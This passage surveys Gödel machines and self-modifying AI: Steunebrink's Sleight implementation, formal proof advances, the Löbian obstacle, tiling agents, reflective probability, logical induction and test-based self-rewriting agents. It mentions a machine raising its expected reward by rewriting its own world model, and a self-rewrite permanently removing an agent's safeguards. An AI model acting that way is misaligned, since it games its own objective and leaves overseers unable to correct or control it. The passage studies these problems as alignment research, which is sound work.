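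That proof relies on knowing which features of a number the rule can use and how they vary. Lu shows that no general procedure can extract this information from a program that computes the features, even if there is only one feature and its value is always 0 or 1. For example, let the feature of n be 1 if another program halts after exactly n steps, and 0 otherwise. Each value is easy to compute, but finding out whether the feature is ever 1 means finding out whether the other program halts. Rice's theorem does not directly give this result, because it covers all programs, while Lu considers only programs that halt on every input.

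The same difficulty arises when comparing two candidate programs. Trying one input after another will eventually reveal any difference between them, but if they agree everywhere, the search never ends, and no general procedure recognises all such pairs. Many of these pairs still have a short proof of agreement, just as elementary algebra settles the example with three digits.

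## Attempts to build a Gödel machine since 2011

Schmidhuber's design gives the machine access to its whole memory but does not specify how to implement this on a real computer. Bas Steunebrink worked on that problem in Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA. He and Schmidhuber wrote *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011) and *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* (2012), and Steunebrink built a programming system called Sleight to run the machine on.

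### A target theorem about programs

The original target theorem compares a state in which switchbit is 1 with the same state in which it is 0. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber found this awkward to implement, partly because the formula never mentions switchprog. Their version compares two *continuations*. A continuation is a description of what a program still has to do. For a robot about to read its fuel gauge, it might be

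{ read gauge; if low then refuel else explore }.

The details of refuelling and exploring can wait, since only one of them will happen. With continuations, the target theorem becomes

u( s, {wait until t; switchprog} ) > u( s, {scheduler} ).

Here s is the state the machine expects to be in shortly before time t. The scheduler is the routine that alternates between solver and proof searcher, so running it means carrying on as before. The utility builds up one instruction at a time. Leaving out some notation, it is

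u(s, c) = E[ r(s, env) + u(s′, c′) ],

where s′ and c′ are the state and continuation after the next instruction. The sum ends when nothing is left to do.

As in the original design, the reward function r comes from the machine doing the evaluating. But the model of the environment comes from the state being evaluated, so that the calculation can use whatever the machine will have learnt by then. Taken literally, this rule leaves a gap that neither paper discusses. Suppose the machine's model predicts that pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and switchprog overwrites it with a model in which the lever always does. The expected reward per pull rises from 0.5 to 1, although the lever hasn't changed. A working machine would have to judge such a rewrite by the old model, or let only observations change the model.

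The "family" in the 2011 title refers to different ways of searching for the theorem. The searcher can list theorems until one has the right form, as in Schmidhuber's original design. It can also start from a promising rewrite, such as an optimisation that compilers already use, and run a copy of the machine's state with and without the rewrite until it can show which is better or time runs out. Starting from a good candidate saves a lot of searching, but the trial run is too slow to cover most of the machine's life, so it can't replace a proof.

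The paper also uses "gödelizing" to mean adding a proof searcher to an existing program. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber call this always harmless, since a computer twice as fast would make up for a searcher that takes half the processor's time. That is true only until the first rewrite, after which the result depends on the axioms and the utility function. They warn that a badly chosen utility function will lead to a poor program.

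### Code that can inspect itself at any moment

A running program can prove things about itself only if it can read its own variables and continuation, and it can act on the proof only if it can also change them. Most modern languages hide both because programmers make too many mistakes with self-modifying code.

An interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs, can provide the access because it holds their variables and continuations as data that it can supply on request. But the interpreter has its own variables and continuation, which are accessible only to whatever runs the interpreter. Exposing them takes a second interpreter, which has the same problem. In the 1980s computer scientists called the resulting series of interpreters a reflective tower, and in theory it was infinite in both directions.

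Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe two ways to run a Gödel machine. In the first, an interpreter runs the machine, and a second copy of the same interpreter runs the first. Both copies share one table of functions and data, so when the program changes an interpreter function in the table, it changes how its own code runs. This needs no new techniques, but it is slow. For their own system they chose the second way, a single interpreter built from very small fixed parts. They list 21 of these, such as adding two numbers or taking the first item of a pair. A program cannot alter them, just as it cannot alter the processor's instruction set. This departs slightly from the idea that the machine can rewrite all its software, but the parts are so small that it loses little.

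Suppose this interpreter is evaluating (2 + 3) × 4. After the addition, it holds the value 5 and a continuation that contains the step "multiply by 4". The continuation is an ordinary list, so the program can use its list instructions to change the 4 to a 5, making the answer 25. In the same way, a program can delete its next hundred steps or insert a call to the proof searcher.

The program can do this between any two steps. One step took about 20 nanoseconds on an average PC of 2009, so the program had some 50 million opportunities a second. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Steunebrink contrasts this with a machine that can change any part of itself, but only at two o'clock each morning. MIRI is a Californian organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and he was collaborating with it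 on the implementation. Most target theorems are about a particular moment, which a Gödel machine restricted in this way would miss.

Sleight consists of a compiler for programs written in Scheme, which is well suited to treating code as data, and a virtual machine that runs the result. It replaces the tower with one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. Sleight moves up a floor by taking a saved state off the stack and running the interpreter from there, and it saves the current state on the stack when it starts a new program a floor below. Steunebrink calls this a "reflective bungalow". The stack came from experimental languages of the 1980s, and he added the very frequent interruptions, which also make it easy to switch between solver and searcher.

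By default, Sleight pauses a process while another process inspects it. This avoids the false readings that Schmidhuber's state2theorem instruction has to test for. A programmer can also let a process inspect itself as it runs, but each inspection then changes the process. A process can cripple itself with a bad change, but according to Steunebrink it can't crash the virtual machine.

### What was finished and what was not

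By 2013 Steunebrink considered the problem of self-inspection at any time solved and was working on the proofs. The machine first needed the *operational semantics* of its own language, the exact rules for what each instruction does to the state. For example, the rule for addition takes two stored numbers, puts their sum in an unused place and continues to the next step of the continuation. These rules serve the same purpose as Schmidhuber's hardware axioms. Steunebrink described them as extremely simple, but he still had to encode them in a program that the system itself could run.

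Automated theorem provers were the next difficulty, because they normally assume their subject stays the same while they reason about it. In a Gödel machine, the subject includes the prover itself, which has limited time and storage and whose memory changes with every line it writes. Steunebrink did not know how well existing provers would work under these conditions. He also mentioned a possible obstacle in Löb's theorem, which limits what a theory can prove about its own reliability.

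The 2011 paper, the 2012 chapter and the 2013 interview all describe an ongoing effort, although the 2011 abstract could suggest that an implementation was ready, since it mentions a virtual machine "capable of running the first Gödel Machine implementation". None of them reports that the system proved a target theorem or rewrote itself as a result. As of 2026 there seems to be no full implementation, and recent work that stays close to the original design is theoretical. For example, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adds an axiom system and a utility function, both of which someone else must supply, to a self-improving program as read-only data and proves theorems about the combination.

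Steunebrink and Schmidhuber wrote in 2011 that implementing a Gödel machine was not as hard as it might seem. They were largely right about self-inspection, but the proving turned out to be harder. In the interview, Steunebrink said he was hedging his bets by also working on AERA, a system meant to grow from a small initial program under human supervision. His later project moved further from the Gödel machine. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) describes software that revises its models of the world and its plans when someone changes its task, say from assembling one product to assembling another. It can reason about whether a combination of parts preserves a safety property, such as staying out of a forbidden area of a factory floor. Such a proof has to establish much less than a Gödel machine's proof, which compares two whole futures. The paper does not mention the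 Gödel machine.

### Is theorem proving still too hard?

The usual explanation for the lack of Gödel machines is that the required proofs are too hard to find. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) surveys systems built on large language models and says they replace "intractable proof obligations" with tests. Wu and colleagues likewise offer their statistical certificate as a practical alternative to searching for proofs. Few people would have disputed this explanation in 2011, but computers have since become much better at finding proofs.

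In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved three of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into the proof language Lean. Some of the problems took it days. In 2025 ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle each produced Lean proofs for five of that year's six problems. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. announced that its system Gauss, with guidance from mathematicians, had written about 25,000 lines of Lean in three weeks to prove a strong form of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. In January 2026 Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 together produced a Lean proof that settled problem 728 on a well-known list of questions posed by Paul Erdős.

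Proofs about software used to take a huge amount of human work. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved in 2009 that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what their specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and the whole effort took around 20 person-years. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications, mostly for small programs, and asked for code and a proof that it was correct. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny (a language designed for such proofs), 44 per cent in a version of Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.

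A Gödel machine could use a trained prover of this kind to propose likely steps, instead of trying proof techniques almost blindly as BIOPS does. The prover would not have to be reliable, because the machine's instructions add only valid lines to a proof. The objection that there are too many candidates to search is therefore much weaker than it was in 2003.

### What a target theorem is about

These successes concern a different kind of statement from a target theorem, which compares the expected rewards of two futures and so needs estimates of which inputs will occur. An Olympiad problem is about numbers or figures that its wording defines completely. A proof of software correctness usually shows that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, so it needs no such estimates.

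A machine that often sorts lists might have a routine that needs n² steps for a list of n items, and a candidate replacement that needs 20 · n · log₂ n. Today's provers could probably show that both routines sort correctly. They could also confirm the following step counts, which are rounded.

| Length of list | Present routine | Candidate | Steps saved by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items | 10,000 | 13,300 | −3,300 |
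| 1,000 items | 1,000,000 | 199,300 | 800,700 |

If only these two lengths occur, switching saves time on average when more than about one list in 245 is long. The proportion of long lists depends on what the environment will send, so the machine cannot prove that this condition holds unless its axioms contain the answer. It must also prove the rest of the target theorem, including that waiting for a better rewrite would not bring a greater benefit.

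Some rewrites avoid the question about the environment. If the candidate gave the same results in fewer steps for every length, the proof would not depend on which lengths occur. It would still have to account for the fact that acting sooner can change what the environment does next. The machine could avoid this problem by delaying each output until the old routine would have produced it, and giving the spare cycles to the proof searcher. It would then remain to prove that giving the searcher more time does no harm, which depends on what the machine will prove in the future.

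Better provers remove part of the old objection. They help most when a rewrite's benefit follows from the code alone, and least when it depends on what will happen outside the machine.

### Neural networks are harder still

A trained prover would create a further difficulty, because a target theorem may have to predict what the prover, a neural network, will find. The same difficulty arises if the solver is a neural network, as most capable AI systems now are.

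A network is easy to describe formally. It multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this over many layers. A common choice of function is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Each unit that uses it is therefore either on or off. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two such units:

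output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Each unit can reach 1, so bounding them separately only shows that the output is at most 2. The output never exceeds 1, because the two units are never on together. Proving this requires checking two cases, x ≥ 0 and x < 0. With n units there can be up to 2^n combinations of on and off, and a proof may have to cover many of them.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 such units, which allows up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations. They showed that checking even simple properties of networks of this type is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their method rules out most combinations without examining them, and they proved several properties, such as that the system gives no warning when the other aircraft is far enough away. Later tools handle much larger networks, though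 today's language models have billions of weights. The properties these tools check are mostly narrow, such as that a tiny change to an image does not alter its label.

Hand-written code can also have too many paths to check one by one, but the programmer usually has a reason why it works, and a proof can follow that reason. For example, someone who writes a program to look up a name in a sorted list knows that the name, if present, lies between two markers that move closer together in every round. The proof consists mainly of showing that each round keeps this true. Training adjusts a network's weights to give good results on examples, without providing such a reason why they work. Researchers can sometimes work out what part of a network does after training, but often only approximately.

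For a Gödel machine with a neural solver, the easiest rewrites to justify would be changes to the code that runs the network. A faster way to multiply the same matrices can be proved equivalent without anybody knowing what the weights mean. But computers round their results, so changing the order of additions can change the output. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Most of a neural network's ability, though, comes from changes to its weights. To accept new weights, a Gödel machine would need a proof that they will lead to more reward in situations it has not yet met, and usually the only evidence is that they did better on tests.

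## Whether the machine can trust a successor that relies on proof

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that an agent which acts only on proofs has trouble approving a successor that does the same. Such a successor ought to be easier to reason about than a trained network, because its rule is short and is the same as the machine's own, while nobody can state why a trained network's weights work. They called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle, in a draft titled *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors of its own kind. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, by Fallenstein and Soares (2014), works through the difficulty in a small model that closely resembles the Gödel machine.

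### Suggester, verifier and fallback

The agent in the model makes one observation o and then takes one action a. EU(o, a) is the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of taking a after observing o. The agent has a formal definition of EU but need not be able to calculate it. It consists of

- a fallback policy π_fb, which names a safe default action for every observation, such as doing nothing;
- a suggester, a clever program that nobody fully trusts, which offers an action a together with a proof in a theory T that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o));
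- a verifier, which checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes a, and otherwise it takes the fallback action.

T could be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The inequality is the model's target theorem, with ≥ as in Schmidhuber's relaxed version. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, because it either takes the fallback action or takes one that T has proved to be at least as good. This holds even if the suggester is malicious, since a harmful suggestion would need a valid proof of a false inequality.

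Now suppose that the suggested action installs a new version of the agent, which has its own suggester, verifier and fallback policy and checks proofs in a theory T′. In an example with invented numbers, the old fallback action, which keeps the present code, has an expected utility of 0.60. The new version will observe sun or rain with equal probability, and its fallback action has an expected utility of 0.80 in the sun and 0.50 in the rain, or 0.65 on average. It takes a different action only if T′ proves that action is at least as good, so installing the new version should have an expected utility of at least 0.65.

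The old agent has to derive this inside T. Let o′ be what the new version observes, π′(o′) the action it will take, π′_fb(o′) its fallback action, and EU′ the expected utility at that point. The derivation runs as follows.

1. The utility of installing the new version is the average of EU′(o′, π′(o′)) over its possible observations. (The model also allows for the chance that the agent breaks down.)
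2. If the new version always took its fallback action, this average would be at least the utility of the old fallback action. In the example, 0.65 ≥ 0.60.
3. For every o′, the new version either takes its fallback action or has a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good. The old agent can prove this by inspecting the new code.
4. Whatever T′ proves is true.
5. By steps 3 and 4, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)) for every o′.
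6. By steps 1, 2 and 5, installing the new version is at least as good as the old fallback action, which is the target theorem.

The premises about the environment and the code can all hold for a rewrite that the agent understands well. Step 4 is a general claim about a theory. In symbols, it requires for every formula φ that

T ⊢ ∀n ( □_T′ φ(n) → φ(n) ),

where □_T′ means "provable in T′". The obvious choice is to let the new version keep the old theory, so that T′ = T. But by Löb's theorem, T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ" only when it proves φ itself. Here φ is the statement that a given action is at least as good as the new fallback action. T could therefore supply step 4 only if it already proved that every possible action is at least as good, which would make the new fallback policy the worst there is.

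Suppose one possible action is to drive into the river, which is worth 0.10 in the sun. The old agent can prove that 0.10 is less than 0.80, but it cannot prove that T has no proof of the opposite, because that would amount to proving T consistent. So it cannot rule out that the new suggester finds such a proof and the new version drives into the river. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) therefore requires the justification to include a proof that the successor's theory is consistent.

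The old agent could instead run the new suggester in advance, once for sun and once for rain. This works for two observations, but the old agent would then be doing all of the new one's thinking. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule this out with their Vingean principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, which requires that an agent be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. A successor is usually worth building only if it makes choices the old agent could not have worked out.

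### The button that nobody presses

Adding step 4 to the theory as an axiom does not solve the problem. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write a theory T with an axiom that T's own theorems are true, but T would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with a simple example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent's only goal is to press a certain button at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press or wait, and waiting leaves its code and situation unchanged. The agent reasons that if it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting longer is fine. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

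In the model, pressing is worth 1, waiting is worth whatever the agent's next action is worth, and the fallback action is to press. The target theorem for waiting is then EU(wait) ≥ 1. The derivation above proves it if step 4 is available, because the next version's fallback action is worth 1 and the next version should do at least as well. But the agent waits forever and achieves nothing. The definition of EU does not prevent this, because for an agent that always waits, it only sets the value of waiting equal to itself.

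The paradox depends on the agent being indifferent to when the button is pressed. If every step of delay cut the value of pressing by 1 per cent, the next version's fallback action would be worth only 0.99, and step 2 would fail. With a deadline, step 2 would fail at the last opportunity, and the agent would press the button then. Many real goals have neither a penalty for delay nor a deadline, such as the goal of someone who wants a disease cured eventually and would value a cure in any century equally.

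An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot prove that waiting is fine, so its verifier rejects the suggestion to wait, and the agent falls back to pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### Weaker and weaker theories

Since T cannot prove its own theorems true, the successor could use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with added axioms stating that the theorems of Tₙ are true. All these theories are consistent if there is an inaccessible cardinal, a very large kind of infinite number that set theorists often assume exists. An agent that uses T₇ can complete step 4 for a successor that uses T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and after seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀, where the method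 stops. The agent also loses some theorems with each rewrite. For example, the move from T₇ to T₆ loses the theorem that T₆ is consistent.

Combining all the Tₙ into one theory does not avoid the countdown. An agent using the combined theory could approve a successor that uses T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, but whichever successor it chooses will use some Tₙ, and the countdown starts from that finite n.

ZFC has infinitely many axioms, and *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that ZFC proves the consistency of any finite set of them. An agent that uses ZFC could therefore approve a successor restricted to a thousand of its axioms, but not one that uses them all. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, and ZFC even proves that, for each finite set of its axioms, it has a proof of that set's consistency. But to prove its own consistency this way, ZFC would also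 have to go from "ZFC proves that this set is consistent" to "this set is consistent" for all the sets at once, which is step 4 again.

Logicians had studied such series of theories long before anyone applied them to AI, but they went from weaker theories to stronger ones. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) defines a reflection principle as the schema □φ → φ, with one axiom for each sentence φ. The version in step 4, which has a variable, is *uniform* reflection. In 1939 Alan Turing started from a theory of arithmetic, added the statement that it is consistent, then the statement that the enlarged theory is consistent, and continued beyond all the finite stages. He showed that every true sentence of the form "every number passes this computable test" has a proof somewhere in a series of this kind. In 1962 Solomon Feferman used uniform reflection to reach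 every true sentence of arithmetic. Neither result provides a method for discovering truths, because beyond the finite stages there are many ways to describe the next theory, and picking a description that leads to the desired proof can require already knowing that the sentence is true.

A person who believes that T₀ is sound can adopt T₁ because of that belief. A proof-based agent that uses T₀ has no proof that T₀ is sound, so its rule lets it move down the series but never up. Moving in either direction adds no new concepts, because □φ is written in ordinary arithmetical symbols and all these theories share one vocabulary, even though their theorems differ.

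### Series that do not run out

An agent could rewrite itself without end if each theory in an infinite series proved the next one trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a construction in which an agent using Tₙ may rely on the theorems of T₍ₙ₊₁₎ if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Checking this for any particular n is a finite calculation, so the agent can always take the next step. The theories stay consistent because they cannot prove the condition for all n at once. But they also prove that some n violates it, and hence that set theory is inconsistent, which is presumably false.

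False theorems of this sort are unavoidable. In a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Yudkowsky presents a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which he calls the Procrastination Theorem. It concerns infinite series of theories that extend Peano arithmetic. If each theory proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, so they can be true only of number systems with extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). Each theory therefore proves something false about the ordinary numbers. For example, it may prove that the agent presses the button at some step n, although no ordinary number n fits.

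Fallenstein found a series without this defect by requiring each theory to prove the truth of only some of the next theory's theorems. All the theories are sound, and Tₙ proves that a theorem of T₍ₙ₊₁₎ is true whenever the theorem has the form "for every ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where a computer can decide ψ for any given k and ℓ. "For every ℓ, the agent does not destroy the world in the first ℓ steps" has this form, but "The agent presses the button at some step" does not. A false sentence of the permitted form has a counterexample that a finite calculation can confirm, so a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove the sentence. A false claim that something will happen at some time has no such counterexample, because at every step the event might still happen later.

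The target theorem takes the permitted form if the agent discounts the future. Suppose that utility is multiplied by 1/2 in the first step, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so that no future is worth more than 1. "Action a is at least as good as the fallback action" is then equivalent to the claim that, for all times T and T′, the utility from a up to T plus the most it could still add is at least the utility from the fallback action up to T′. Suppose a is in fact worth 0.50 and the fallback action 0.60. After five steps, either action can add at most 1/32, or about 0.03. The total for a can then reach at most 0.53, while the fallback action has already produced at least 0.57, so a finite calculation refutes the claim that a is at least as good. With computable utilities and discount factors, an agent using these theories can justify an unlimited number of rewrites. The method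 does not work for an agent that values a result equally whenever it comes.

Other authors changed something besides the series of theories. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver observes that the problem is much harder if the second agent may act on its own. The problem might be easier for a self-modifying machine that could rewrite only certain parts of its code, but Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine without such a restriction. Even with a fixed proof checker, his machine would still face much of the difficulty, because comparing two futures requires a proof about what the checker will let through. Weaver also develops a logic with a predicate for "assertible", which is meant to serve some of the purposes of "true" without the paradoxes.

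*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) avoids Löb's theorem by removing one of the premises used to derive it. Its agents do not always know whether they know something. This may suit human beliefs, but it does not suit a Gödel machine's theorems, because a theory with enough arithmetic can always prove that its theorems are provable, as long as "provable" keeps its meaning.

### How far the obstacle applies to Gödel machines

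In Fallenstein and Soares's model, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to become another suggester-verifier agent, which has a fallback of the same kind, and so on. Carrying on unchanged counts as a rewrite into an identical machine. If a Gödel machine considers a rewrite into another Gödel machine with the same theory, it cannot prove that theory consistent. It could accept successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

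Fallenstein and Soares also find a problem with the other side of Schmidhuber's comparison. A target theorem has to show that the rewrite is strictly better than carrying on, and carrying on also means running a machine that relies on A. If A were inconsistent, the searcher might find a contradiction and use it to "prove" any rewrite worthwhile, including, by luck, the best one possible. The machine cannot rule this out because it cannot prove A consistent. They conclude that the machine cannot prove any action strictly better than carrying on.

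This conclusion is too strong. In the earlier example with jobs and rewards, the upper limit on the reward from carrying on came from the environment's cap on rewards and the time a new proof would take. That limit would hold whatever program the machine adopted later, even one it adopted because of a contradiction. The lower limit on the reward from switching didn't require trust in later proofs either, because the rewrite shut down the proof searcher. The same goes for Schmidhuber's lever, where pressing at once already earns the maximum. The obstacle blocks proofs that depend on the quality of the machine's own later theorems, but not proofs that find limits on reward in some other way.

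Some rewrites that keep the searcher may also avoid this problem. Suppose a faster solver would earn 1.5 per step where the old one earns 1, and the machine can show that the searcher will make the same later rewrites at the same times whether or not it switches solvers. A false theorem would then do the same damage in either case, so the damage would cancel out when the machine compares them. Speeding up the searcher itself is harder to justify than Schmidhuber expected. If A has false theorems, a faster searcher may reach a ruinous rewrite sooner, and the machine has to show that this will not happen.

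A machine with a finite lifetime can run only finitely many proof techniques. If its environment also has finitely many possible reactions, a finite calculation determines whether any of those techniques would produce a false target theorem. Löb's theorem does not rule out a proof of the answer, but the proof may be about as long as the search it describes, for the same reasons that the consistency check in the earlier example was so hard to drop.

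Schmidhuber answers worries about later self-changes by saying that a single target theorem covers them all, but this applies only once the machine has found a proof. Löb's theorem limits which proofs it can find. In particular, it rules out the argument most people would give first, that the successor will be careful because it too will demand proofs.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

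Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that accepts a high probability instead of proof might therefore be able to trust itself. But to do this it must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which can lead to a version of the liar paradox.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a way round the paradox by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They add to the formal language a symbol P for the probability that the system itself assigns to a sentence. For all fractions a and b, they then require that

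if a < P(φ) < b, then P( a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b ) = 1.

If the system assigns φ a probability strictly between a and b, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability lies in that range. Christiano and his co-authors prove that some assignment of probabilities satisfies both this requirement and the ordinary laws of probability.

The sentence λ states "P(λ) is less than 0.5". If the system gave λ a probability below 0.5, it would be certain that λ is true, so the probability would have to be 1. If it gave λ a probability above 0.5, it would be certain that λ is false, so the probability would have to be 0. That leaves exactly 0.5. The requirement then makes the system certain that P(λ) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or in any narrower range around 0.5, but not that it equals 0.5, so the system can give λ a probability of 0.5 without contradicting itself. It has access to its own probabilities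 to any desired precision, but not exactly. MIRI called this a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth.

The result shows that such an assignment exists but gives no practical way to calculate it. Fallenstein and Soares add that the procrastination paradox returns in almost the same form. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the paradox again in a related system, in which programs consult an idealised device about the behaviour of programs that consult the same device. The device can consistently report both that no agent presses the button and that, with probability 1, someone eventually does.

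A condition named after the logician Haim Gaifman would forbid this combination. It requires the probability that something happens at *some* step to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that it happens by step n. If the agent never presses the button, the limit is 0. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows a drawback of the condition. In the framework of Gaifman and Marc Snir, where arithmetic keeps its ordinary meaning, no probability function that arithmetic can define covers all the sentences of the language. Such a function would give 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, so it would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Every computable function is definable in arithmetic, so no computer could calculate these probabilities.

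Logical induction gives up exactness so that it can be computed. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a program that gives mathematical sentences prices between 0 and 1, which act as probabilities. It revises the prices every day as a theorem prover slowly lists what it has proved. Before anyone has calculated the 10^100th digit of π, for example, a reasonable price for "it is a 7" is 0.1. Traditionally, such prices must not allow any set of bets that guarantees a loss, but meeting that standard would require knowing all the logical consequences of one's beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

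This implies a form of self-trust. In the long run, if the program supposes that its price for a sentence next month will be above 0.7, its price today under that supposition will be about 0.7 or more. If its theory is consistent, then for any computable function f, the program also comes to believe on day n that the theory has no contradiction provable in f(n) symbols. It does not need a proof of this, which could be enormously long. However, there is no guaranteed date by which these results hold, and the early prices can be almost anything. The number of sentences with a price grows from day to day, but they all belong to the prover's language.

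### An agent with no reason to change itself

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would choose not to modify its later self. They describe their results as mathematical sketches. Their agent follows updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have committed to before making any observation. A policy is a table that assigns an action to each observation, and some actions change other entries in the table.

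One version of the theory chooses the whole table at once. The proof that self-modification brings no advantage in this version assumes only that utility depends on the agent's outward behaviour. Every self-modifying policy then has a counterpart that behaves the same way without modifying anything. Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this, because a single calculation fixes every later choice in advance and no stage of the agent has to trust another.

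The other version chooses one entry at a time, which can lead to a worse outcome. In their example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice. Its memory is erased in between, but it is told which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it gives probability q to the other choice being red, red is worth 5q dollars and green 10(1 − q). Red therefore looks better whenever q is above two thirds, although choosing green twice would pay twice as much as choosing red twice. An agent that chose red on this basis would have reason to modify itself.

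Demski and colleagues first exclude such traps with an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". In their last theorem, they replace it with five narrower assumptions and conclude that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The agent must know that its later actions will come from its decision rule, but it need not know which actions they will be. It must also either judge accurately how good those actions will be or overestimate them. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

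Another of the five assumptions is that a self-modification changes only one entry in the table and causes no further self-modifications. A Gödel machine that rewrites its proof searcher changes its behaviour in countless situations, and the rewrite usually leads to more rewrites. The theorem also shows only that the agent has no reason to change, whereas a Gödel machine needs a reason to accept a good change. A searcher that ran twice as fast but otherwise behaved the same would add no value in this model, because computing time does not affect utility. The observations, actions and utility function are also fixed, so the agent cannot change how it describes the world.

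A continuation, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to do without the accurate estimates. It does not appear to have been peer reviewed. Its first theorem shows that if the agent misjudges the value of its later choices by at most ε, a self-modifying action can look better than the alternatives by at most ε. Further theorems show that, for an agent that learns over many rounds from a finite set of actions, the *average* apparent advantage of self-modification falls towards zero, under conditions on how the agent's choices affect one another and how well its estimates follow the rewards.

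An average can fall to zero while errors continue. If the agent badly misjudged a self-modification in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, it would make only ten such errors in a billion rounds, and the theorem's conclusion would still hold. But one of those ten rewrites might permanently remove the agent's safeguards. Repeated trials give little protection because, as Demski and colleagues observe, an agent cannot learn how good a permanent self-modification is when no finite period shows all its consequences.

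## Accepting changes by test or statistics instead of proof

Before he designed the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber had let programs rewrite themselves without proving anything. The success-story algorithm, which he developed with colleagues in the 1990s, judges changes after making them. According to *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), at checkpoints it undoes recent changes that were not followed by a higher long-term rate of reward.

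Suppose a program earns a reward of 100 in its first 1,000 steps, makes change A, earns 200 in the next 1,000, makes change B, and earns 150 in the 1,000 after that. It has averaged 0.175 per step since A, compared with 0.15 over its whole run, so the algorithm keeps A. It has averaged only 0.15 since B, which is below the average since A, so the algorithm undoes B. This may be a mistake, because the environment may have become harder. The program runs only once, so it cannot repeat those steps without B to check. A bad change also lowers its reward until the next checkpoint, and the program cannot undo a change that destroys it.

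### Agents that rewrite their own code

Language models made this approach much more powerful because they can write plausible changes to a program. The systems described here consist of a language model and a *harness*, the code that gives the model its instructions and tools. They rewrite the harness but don't change the model's weights.

Xunjian Yin and colleagues presented Gödel Agent in 2024. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls it the first self-referential agent framework built on a language model and inspired by the Gödel machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the agent works by "monkey patching", replacing a program's functions in memory while the program runs. The agent can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and it relies on feedback from tasks instead of the proof a Gödel machine would need.

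An agent that becomes better at its tasks does not necessarily become better at rewriting itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to several earlier systems, including Gödel Agent. They chose programming as the task for their own system because modifying an agent's harness is itself a programming task.

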